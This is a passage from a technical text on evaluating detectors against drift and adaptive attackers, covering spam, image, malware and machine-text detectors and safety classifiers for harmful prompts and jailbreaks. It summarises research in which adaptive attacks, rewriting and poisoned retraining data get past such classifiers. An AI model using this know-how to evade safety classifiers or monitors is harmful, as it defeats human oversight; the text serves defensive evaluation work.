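### Why a fixed test set gives the wrong answer

The detector in the earlier bell-curve example has a threshold of 2.33, which gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 50%. If attackers can lower an attack's score by up to 1 point, any attack that originally scored below 3.33 can get under the threshold, and the TPR falls to 16%.

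The operator responds by lowering the threshold to 1.33 and tests it on attacks collected earlier, catching 84% of them. Once the new threshold is in use, attackers lower their scores to just under 1.33, and the TPR is only 50%.

| Threshold | Attacks in the test | FPR | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.33 | Original attacks | 1% | 50% |
| 2.33 | After attackers respond | 1% | 16% |
| 1.33 | Attacks collected under the old threshold | 9% | 84% |
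| 1.33 | After attackers respond again | 9% | 50% |

The 84% is a correct measurement on the wrong data.

### The order of moves

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game. The operator first trains a filter on email the spammer hasn't altered. The spammer then makes the lowest-cost changes that get each message past that filter, provided the cost is less than the value of getting through. The operator then uses a filter that accounts for those changes. The researchers point out that methods for handling drift don't solve this problem, because they allow for data that changes over time but not in response to the classifier.

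They ran the game on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, with three different limits on what the spammer could change.

| Permitted changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

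The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of spam to catching none, and it flagged two legitimate messages in every case. The other filter did much better, but it relied on exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. In the added-words version, when both sides kept responding to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave a general form of the game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A player called Contestant knows f and may change an input x into y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant's best response is:

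Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 when a classification changes from −1 to 1, so it changes a rejected input only if an accepted version costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that f gives the input Contestant submits, Δ(x), the correct label of the original input, h(x), so a disguised attack still counts as an attack.

People who respond to a detector may also have nothing to hide. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits students partly by how many books their parents own, which gives any parent a reason to buy books. Dalvi and colleagues let only spammers change their messages. If harmless users also respond, as when students reword their own essays to avoid a false accusation, the test has to alter and score examples from both classes.

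Operators sometimes keep a detector secret so that nobody can respond to it. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, since details leak and outsiders can often infer them from the detector's decisions. Secrecy also makes attackers harder to predict, because they respond to their own estimate of the detector. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that even small differences between that estimate and the real classifier can greatly increase errors if the operator ignores them. An operator who publishes the classifier instead may be unable to calculate the best one, since *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the global optimum is computationally intractable.

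### Performative risk and stability

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extend this to any model whose use changes the data, even if nobody is trying to fool it. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that they may default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a detector's settings, including its threshold, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels once that detector is in use. With ℓ as the loss on one example Z, the performative risk is:

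PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because they determine both the detector's decisions and the data. Using a fixed test set replaces D(θ) with D(θ₀), where θ₀ is the settings in use when the data was collected. In the threshold example, 84% is the TPR on D(old threshold) and 50% is the TPR on D(new threshold).

The best detector minimises PR(θ). Perdomo and colleagues call it performatively optimal, and distinguish it from a performatively stable one, which is the best detector for the data that it produces itself:

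θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Their example of the difference between stable and optimal models is a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the probability of heads is 0.5 + θX. The prediction also affects the coin. In one case, the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. If the first model always predicts 0.5 (θ = 0), repeated retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable value, 0.25. At that value, the performative risk, measured as squared error, is 0.1875. The optimal value is θ = 1/3, with a risk of 0.1833.

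If someone collects fresh data while θ is 0.25, they will find no better model for those data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Likewise, a detector can be the best choice for today's traffic even though switching to another would give better results once attackers had responded to the switch.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much when the model does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach one. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data, which is doubtful when attackers learn new techniques over time.

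### What an adaptive test has to specify

No formula gives D(θ) for a real detector, so a tester has to play the adversary. The result means little unless the tester settles five things in advance:

1. **Permitted changes.** Image researchers usually limit how far each pixel may move. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that such a limit may not matter for malware, which only has to evade detection and still do its damage.
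2. **Knowledge.** Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use three levels. The adversary may be unaware of the detector, may know what type it is and how the developer trained it, or may know everything, including its weights.
3. **Tries and feedback.** The tester states how many inputs the adversary may submit and whether the adversary sees scores, decisions or nothing.
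4. **Proof of effect.** A changed input has to do what the original was meant to do. If a reworded jailbreak gets past the filter but no longer produces a harmful answer, the attack has failed.
5. **Threshold.** The tester fixes the threshold on harmless data that played no part in building the detector, and reports the FPR on further harmless data.

The evaluation should measure the worst-case detection rate, the share of attacks that the detector would flag in every permitted version. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attack methods and scoring each input by whichever works best on it. Suppose one method gets 40% of attacks past the detector and another gets 30% past, including 10% that get past with both. Reporting only the stronger method gives a detection rate of 60%. Counting an attack as missed if either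 method works lowers the rate to 40%.

### What a failed attack shows

A tester can rarely try every permitted change, so a better attack than the best one found might exist. The detection rate against the best attack found is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case rate. If every attack fails, the upper bound is 100%, and the true worst-case rate could be anything up to that.

A lower bound on the worst-case detection rate requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given input can alter the decision. Suppose testers get 300 of 1,000 attacks past a detector, and certificates cover 400 of the others. The worst-case detection rate is then between 40% and 70%. A certificate applies only to the changes it defines as permitted, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports successful attacks on certified defences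 too.

Random testing is a poor substitute for testing against an adversary. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an adversary searches for one deliberately.

Carlini and Wagner's work shows that a failed attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. They tested a detector that runs an image through randomly altered copies of a network and flags the image if the answers vary. Their first tailored attack seemed to show that the detector was fairly robust, since it caught 60% of the adversarial images. They then worked out why the attack had performed badly and designed another, which succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

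### Fifty tries

The protection a detector gives also depends on how many times the adversary can try. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all n attempts is 0.95^n. For fifty attempts that is 7.7%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through.

| Detection rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 1,000 tries |
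| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

Keeping the chance of a success in fifty tries below 10% would take a detection rate of about 99.8%.

Real tries are rarely independent. Sending the same prompt to the same detector fifty times gives the same answer each time, and small variations may all fail for the same reason. An attacker who learns from each rejection can do better than the table shows. The operator can also limit the number of tries. If the operator closes an account after its third flagged prompt, the chance of success at 95% detection drops to 14% per account, although the attacker may open another.

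### How image defences failed their tests

Most of the rules for adaptive testing come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Some developers tried to build classifiers that classify these images correctly, and others built detectors to flag them.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple data.

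One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew everything about the detector succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more than without the detector. An attacker who knew the detector's design but not its weights succeeded 98% of the time. This attacker had to make larger changes, but only 4% larger than the same attack needed against an undefended classifier.

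Another detector relied on a quirk of the dataset, where border pixels were nearly always blank in the original digits but not in the altered ones. It did well on the digits but was useless on colour photographs, much as a detector that relies on formatting fails when the formatting changes.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust against attackers with full knowledge. Seven stalled the usual search for adversarial examples without removing the examples. Tailored attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table shows accuracy on altered images for four of the defences.

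| Defence | Original evaluation | Tailored attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding, trained on altered images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The two defences that withstood the attacks both trained the classifier on altered images, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding to this kind of training made the classifier less robust, although the original evaluation had suggested a large gain.

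Athalye and colleagues also list ways to tell whether an attack is failing because of its own flaws. An adversary who may change an image without limit should always succeed. Allowing larger changes should make success more likely, and an adversary with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with less. If a test's results don't fit this pattern, its detection rate is poor evidence of how well the defence works.

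By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen recent defences they chose, although almost all had been through such a test. Their attacks used only known tools and were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be fully automated.

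These studies led to a fairly consistent set of rules:

- State the adversary's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, and make a claim that someone could disprove. Anyone who then says they have broken the defence has to stay within those limits.
- Design the attacks for the finished detector, and start again if the detector changes.
- Use strong attacks. One of the ten detectors caught 99% of images from simple attacks, but against a stronger one it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered images.
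- Report the TPR together with the FPR, including the TPR at a 1% FPR.
- Test on more than one dataset, and release the code.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent language-model defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

None of this proves that the next detector will fail. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that compares a batch of images with known clean ones instead of judging each image separately. They report that it withstands an adaptive attack they designed, which is better evidence than a fixed test set would give. But most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested had also survived their developers' adaptive attacks, so surviving an attack by someone else would be more convincing.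 The detector also tests for any difference from the clean images, so harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger it.

### A detector that flagged 77% of clean images

An adaptive test can also go wrong because of the threshold. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied images altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise them, while the classifier still gives the original label with full confidence. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence caught none of these images, while one based on Mahalanobis distance from clean images caught all of them at an FPR of 5%.

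This detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker took it into account. At least 99% of the images kept their original label. A second copy of the detector, fitted on different images, failed in the same way, so the attacker only needed to know what type of detector was in use.

One variant, which models the features of each class separately, flagged 100% of the adaptive images at every setting of the attack, but it also flagged 77% of clean images not used to fit it. Its threshold came from the same clean images that Borji had used to fit the detector. When Borji instead set the threshold for a 5% FPR on separate clean images, the detection rate on adaptive images fell to 0%.

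The images used to fit the detector got unusually low scores, so the threshold was too low for most new images, as with the jailbreak detectors that took reference prompts and threshold prompts from the same collection. Modelling each class separately probably made this worse, since the detector had to estimate more quantities from fewer images per class.

The attack success rate alone would not have revealed the mistake, so an adaptive test needs a false positive rate measured on separate harmless data just as much as a fixed test does.

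### Are these adversaries realistic?

Most people who attack a chatbot or a spam filter don't have its weights, a research team and unlimited computing power. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised earlier work on adversarial classification for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Attackers also have budgets. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, a spammer doesn't disguise a message if doing so costs more than it earns. Carlini and colleagues accept that the right test depends on its purpose, and that the usual limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well.

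The objection is right that a worst-case rate doesn't predict the average detection rate in use. If a share a of attacks comes from people who adapt to the detector, then:

overall TPR = (1 − a) × (TPR on ready-made attacks) + a × (TPR on adaptive attacks)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of ready-made attacks and 10% of adaptive ones. Its overall TPR is 93% if 2% of attacks are adaptive, and 52.5% if half are. The operator of a spam filter might reasonably accept 93%. If a single successful attack could do serious harm, the average matters much less than whether a determined attacker can get through.

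The share of attacks that are adaptive can rise quickly, because working jailbreaks spread online and people without technical skills can reword machine-written text until a commercial detector no longer flags it.

Limited knowledge may not hinder attackers much. Carlini and Wagner's attacker without the weights did nearly as well as the one with them, and Borji's attack worked on a detector it had not targeted. Lowd and Meek give efficient ways to learn enough about some simple classifiers to attack them. Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for detectors that developers release publicly, such as several of the prompt filters in earlier sections, because anyone can download the weights.

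A practical approach is to test the detector against the strongest attacker first. A detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, provided that both may make the same changes. If the detector fails, evaluators can repeat the test with attackers who have less knowledge, fewer tries or a smaller budget to find out what an attacker needs to succeed. The operator can then compare those requirements with the knowledge and resources of likely attackers.

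## Detectors that are updated while in use

An operator can respond to drift and adversaries by updating the detector after release. The operator may retrain it monthly on newly labelled examples, change its threshold, or have it adjust automatically to unlabelled inputs. The test then has to cover the whole updating procedure, because the detector in use is no longer the one the developer released.

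### Keeping the future out of the test

The evaluation replays the past in order:

1. Sort the examples by date and train the first version of the detector on the earliest ones.
2. Let the detector score the next period, such as a month, and record its decisions.
3. Update the detector, using only the inputs and labels that the operator would have had by then.
4. Repeat, and report a score for each period.

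Labels need the same care as inputs. In malware research, labels often come from antivirus programs, and their verdicts on a new app can keep changing for about a year. A replay that retrains the detector in April on the final labels for March's apps therefore gives it information its operator would not have had then.

Random splits ignore dates altogether. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on two well-known detectors of Android malware, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They set three rules for a realistic test:

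- Every training app is older than every test app.
- The malware and the harmless apps in each test period come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test matches the share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The table shows F1 with the share of malware held at 10%.

| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
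| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training apps older than test apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training set, but a detector in use will keep encountering new families. If the harmless apps are newer than the malware, the detector can also score well by recognising which Android version an app was written for.

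Breaking the third rule inflates F1 even when the dates are in order, because F1 depends on the share of positives in the test set. When the detectors were trained on 90% malware, increasing the share of malware in the test set from 10% to 90% raised Drebin's F1 from 0.45 to 0.94 and MaMaDroid's from 0.30 to 0.96. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test set with 86% malware.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues average the monthly scores into an area under time:

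AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, over each pair of neighbouring months, of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, for example F1, and N is the number of months. Over 24 months, a neural network with the same input features as Drebin had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin, although the two had scored about equally in cross-validation. Drebin did better for the first few months, so an operator who retrains often might still prefer it. AUT doesn't show this early advantage, because monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the same AUT as a steady 0.6.

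In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 Android apps over five years and to Windows and PDF malware, where drift was weaker. They concluded that detectors need regular retraining and retuning to stay stable.

### When the detector chooses what to learn from

Analysts can label only a small fraction of new apps, so many drift-adaptive detectors select the apps they classify with the least confidence for labeling. Some also withhold their least confident predictions until a person has reviewed them. Both practices depend on the detector being less confident when it is wrong, which F1 does not measure.

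*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tests this directly with a framework called AURORA. The expanded study covers ten Android classifiers, including Drebin; its neural counterpart, DeepDrebin; CADE, which measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known class; HCC, which compares an app with its nearest training examples; and DRMD, which learns when to withhold a prediction. The study also covers Transcendent, an add-on that checks how unusual an app is among known members of its predicted class.

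Each classifier started with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. Every month it scored the new apps, then received labels for 400 of them and updated itself. Herzog and colleagues report the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, using these measures:

- **Ranking of errors (E-AURC).** Sort the month's predictions from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. Then subtract the average for a perfect ranking, which puts every error last.
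- **Error capture.** This is the share of the month's errors that fall among the 400 least certain predictions. A random choice would capture 11.7%.
- **Effect of withholding.** This is the change in F1 when the classifier withholds its least certain predictions, with a threshold set on the previous six months to withhold about 400 a month.
- **Stability.** This is the median slope over all pairs of months, computed for F1, for the ranking of errors and for the share of predictions withheld.

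Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and gets one wrong. If the error is its least confident prediction, the error rates over its one, two, three, four and five most confident predictions are 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 20%, which average 4%. If the error is its most confident prediction, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, which average 46%. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, but E-AURC is 0 in the first and about 42 points in the second.

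| Classifier and confidence score | F1 | E-AURC (lower is better) | Errors captured | Change in F1 from withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 |
| HCC, class probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 |
| HCC, comparison with neighbours | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 |
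| CADE, distance from class centres | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 |

DRMD has the highest F1, but DeepDrebin ranks its errors best. None of the 16 combinations of classifier and score captured as much as a third of the errors. Among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance score rated most typical, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the overall rate, even though the score is based on the idea that mistakes lie far from the class centres.

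Withholding uncertain predictions lowered F1 for nine of the 16. This can happen because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that the classifier gets right. For example, a classifier with 50 true positives, 50 missed malware apps and 50 false alarms has an F1 of 0.50. If it withholds 40 of the true positives, 10 of the misses and 20 of the false alarms, F1 falls to 0.22. The analysts who review the withheld apps may still catch the malware among them, so a lower F1 on the remaining predictions doesn't prove that the whole system got worse.

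All 16 also lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month despite the updates, although on some older datasets F1 stayed flat or rose for most classifiers. On AndroZoo, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, while the AUROC for separating its errors from its correct predictions fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An operator who tracked only F1 would have seen it improve and had no reason to suspect that DeepDrebin's confidence had become useless for choosing what to label.

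The replay assumes that analysts return correct labels immediately, so real updates would probably work less well.

### Learning from one labelled class

In test-time adaptation, a detector updates its own parameters during use, based only on the unlabelled inputs it receives. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) applies this method to detecting machine-written text. A single text from an unfamiliar model may pass as human, but texts from the same model or rewriting tool tend to resemble one another, so a large batch can reveal the pattern.

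No method can work if the two kinds of text are the same. The total-variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most TV. This puts a limit on balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is 0.6, no detector can exceed 80% accuracy, and none can catch more than 61% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. As machine writing comes closer to human writing, TV approaches 0 and the accuracy limit approaches 50%.

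Ren and colleagues therefore assume separability, meaning that some classifier of the type they train can tell all human text from all machine text, rewritten or not. The detector then needs only labelled human text and an unlabelled batch that mixes both kinds. In this approach, called positive-unlabelled learning, the detector must classify all the labelled human texts as human, but as few of the unlabelled texts as it can.

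Suppose the batch holds 600 human texts and 400 machine-written ones. The human texts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the detector has to accept them too. It can reject the other 400 without breaking the rule, so the lowest share of the batch it can accept is 60%, which only a perfect detector achieves. The detector does not need this figure as an input.

The training program estimates what share of the batch is human-written and sets aside that share, choosing the texts that look most human. It then trains the detector on the rest, labeled as machine-written, and repeats the process. The detector is DistilBERT, a small language model, and training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

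Separability seems to hold only approximately for the single sentences that Ren and colleagues mostly use, because detectors trained on labelled data from the right language model usually scored above 89% but not perfectly. The rule also requires human writing to stay the same. If human writing has drifted, the rule pushes the detector to reject the new human texts along with the machine-written ones. The researchers handle this drift by swapping the roles, using labelled machine text and an unlabelled batch. That version requires machine text to stay the same, so neither version's assumption holds for a batch in which both have changed.

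### Rewritten text, new models and older writing

The main experiments use abstracts of scientific papers and versions written by language models. The commercial detector Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary machine-written abstracts. An automated search then produced rewriting instructions designed to evade Pangram, and Pangram's detection rate fell to 27.0%. The adapting detector caught 93.3% after training on an unlabelled batch that included the rewritten text.

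Those two figures come from different operating points. Pangram's balanced accuracy implies that it flagged almost no human abstracts, before or after the rewriting. The adapting detector's published figures for a later round imply that it flagged about 10% of human sentences. It also had the harder task, since it judged sentences while Pangram judged whole abstracts. The size of its advantage over Pangram is uncertain without a TPR for both detectors at the same FPR and text length.

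Ordinary retraining is a fairer comparison. Over three rounds, Ren and colleagues retrained a DistilBERT detector on labelled machine text from all earlier rounds. The adversary responded after each retraining, so the detector was always one round behind. In the last round, the retrained detector caught 49.2% of the machine-written sentences and the adapting detector caught 99%, both with an FPR of about 10%. A copy of the adapting detector that used an old batch also failed, so the protection comes from fresh batches, and between updates the detector is as exposed as any fixed one.

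New language models cause errors even when nobody tries to evade detection. A detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34.0% of the model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI, though Pangram improved greatly with a new version in May. Pangram had reported a rate of 99.5% for the same model. Ren and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, but text length and subject may matter. The adapting detector did about as well on each new model as a detector trained on labelled text from that model.

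Drift in human writing causes false alarms. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from 2010 and tested them on later human-written abstracts, all from before chatbots.

| Detector | FPR on 2010 sentences | FPR on 2020 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Adapting, with labelled machine text | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Adapting, with labels of both kinds | 8.9% | 14.1% |

A widely used method for estimating the machine-written share of a collection gave 15.1% for the 2020 sentences, when the true share was close to zero. Adaptation has a drawback here, because the version with only machine text labelled was worse at detecting machine text.

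### An alarm for shifting scores

Updating on every batch may be unnecessary if the operator can tell when the data have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm for such changes on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 5% of the earlier scores and 40% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.35.

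Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection. The 800 configurations covered five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds for each classifier. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts (86.6% before a correction to the code). With the shorter window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

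The monitor never missed a shift completely. The other 13.2% were cases with a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. The streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that correctly gives the new attacks high scores will also set off the alarm. The result therefore doesn't show that the monitor can detect when a classifier has become less accurate.

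Smaller changes were harder to detect. The KS monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic had shifted. In a simulation, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift in 4% of the traffic after about 930 prompts.

### Conformal thresholds after the alarm

Once the alarm sounds, Leong's system is meant to adjust its threshold without new labels. It uses conformal prediction, which lets a classifier give a set of labels instead of one. For each of n labelled examples, the procedure computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then sets the threshold q with the same ranking rule that Yun and colleagues applied to harmless images. For a target of 90% and 300 examples, q is the 271st lowest value.

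For a new prompt, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4. When the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.95, the set contains only "harmful". When it gives "harmful" a probability of 0.5, the set contains both labels and the classifier abstains. The set's coverage is how often it contains the correct label, and it is at least 90% if new prompts come from the same distribution as the examples.

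After a shift, the guarantee no longer holds. Leong's system therefore gives more weight to the old examples that look most like the new prompts and recomputes the threshold q. It estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones using their internal activations. The table shows coverage with the old and new thresholds.

| Safety classifier | Before the shift | Collected jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts |
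| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 82.5%, then 98.5% | 39.5%, then 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 79.0%, then 81.0% | 36.5%, then 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 54.0%, then 56.0% | 17.5%, then 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69.0%, then 76.5% | 19.0%, then 19.5% |

The method helped DeBERTa on these two shifts but raised its coverage by only two points on attacks optimised against it. For the other three classifiers, old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart that every old example got the lowest permitted weight. These equal weights carried no information about the shift, and the small remaining gains come at least partly from a quirk of the formula. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on the collected jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma, but Leong didn't repeat this on the other shifts.

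Higher coverage doesn't always mean better decisions. A classifier that always answers "harmless or harmful" has 100% coverage but is useless. Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained. The old examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a much larger change than the weighting is designed to correct.

### What can go wrong with the update

An adapting detector can fail without any visible sign. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, note that the accuracy of adapted models sometimes drops to nearly zero after a severe shift or a long period of adaptation. Their alarm estimates a minimum error rate from the model's uncertainty. If the model is now uncertain about 30% of inputs, and it was uncertain but correct on 8% of the source data, its error rate should be at least 22%. The alarm sounds when this minimum,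 after an allowance for sampling error, is clearly above the error rate on the source data.

In the researchers' experiments, the alarm reliably detected real failures without false alarms. But it works poorly if the model becomes confident in its mistakes, because those errors no longer count towards the minimum. This happened to DeepDrebin on AndroZoo, so the alarm could fail to go off when a detector like that needs attention.

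Small batches can also lead to bad updates. Leong randomly split inputs from a single source into groups of 300 and 200, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It classified 94% of its training examples correctly, but its AUROC on new examples was 0.53, close to chance. With 768 activations per input, it had fit chance differences between the groups. Ren and colleagues varied the amount of machine text in the batch and found that fairly small amounts were enough, at least for scientific abstracts.

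The method also did relatively well on batches with text from several language models. But the false-alarm rate of Leong's KS monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when a harmless mix of ordinary requests, code and creative writing replaced a uniform set of prompts. Setting the alarm threshold on similarly mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Nobody has properly tested adaptation to current human writing, because text published after 2022 may be machine-written. The comparison of writing from 2010 with writing from 2020 is a substitute that could understate the problem if people have started to write more like chatbots. Ren and colleagues suggest paying writers for verified text, but point out that paid writing would differ from other human writing too.

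An adversary may also try to influence the update. Ren and colleagues' adversary rewrites the texts it wants to pass off as human, but doesn't submit other texts to distort the batch. Leong's tests include attacks that already fool the classifier. The alarm failed in 38 of 40 runs with these attacks, because successful attacks get the same low scores as harmless prompts. An operator who updates only after an alarm would therefore not respond to them.

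In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot tested an adversary who contributes to the retraining data. The contributed programs were harmless and correctly labelled, but the adversary had designed them to help later malware evade detection. That malware succeeded only if the classifier labelled it harmless and it was not among the 500 most unusual programs, which CADE or Transcendent selected for human review. Adding more poisoned programs sometimes lowered the overall success rate, because the retrained drift detector learned to place programs with the adversary's changes far from ordinary harmless ones. An attack that works on a classifier alone may therefore fail against the whole updating system. These tests involve retraining with labels and don't cover detectors that adapt to unlabelled batches.

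## Combining the modes into one evaluation

Each mode leaves something out, so an operator choosing between detectors needs results from several modes and a rule for turning them into a decision.

| Mode | Training data | Data for the threshold | Test data | What a failure means | What the mode can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | Source data | Separate source data | Unseen source examples | The detector struggles even on familiar inputs | Behaviour on any other data |
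| Unseen source | All sources but one | The training sources | The left-out source | The detector relies on cues from its own sources, or the sources define attacks differently | Reliance on a cue that all the sources share |
| Fixed threshold | Source data | Harmless source data | Target data | The scores moved, the ranking failed, or both | How much a few labels would recover |
| Few-shot recalibration | Source data, sometimes with a few target labels | A few target labels | Other target data | There were too few labels, or the detector's features don't suit the new data | Performance before the labels arrive |
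| Harmless inputs | Any, fixed before the test | Any, fixed before the test | Harmless inputs, often ones that resemble attacks | People who send such inputs will face false alarms | Missed attacks, and how common such inputs are |
| Adaptive | Any, fixed before the attack | Separate harmless data | Attacks changed in response to the detector, and harmless inputs | An adversary with the stated knowledge and budget can get through | Safety against a better attack |
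| Updating | Whatever the operator had by each date | Whatever the operator had by each date | Inputs from the next period | The updates lag behind the changes or make the detector worse | Changes unlike any in the past data |

### Two invented detectors

Suppose a company is choosing between two prompt filters, A and B. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives TPR, then FPR.

| Mode | A | B |
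| --- | --- | --- |
| In distribution | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.01 |
| Frozen, on a new source | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.02 |
| Recalibrated on the new source | 0.88 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.01 |

Filter A does better than filter B in distribution. On the new source, with both filters frozen, A misses twice as many attacks as B and raises five times as many false alarms. A few labelled examples then restore most of A's performance, and it again does better than B.

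The company should therefore choose A if it will have labels soon after release, and B if it won't. It can't base this choice on the in-distribution result, because that result is the same in both cases.

### What the errors cost

A TPR and an FPR become a single figure once the operator puts a price on each kind of error:

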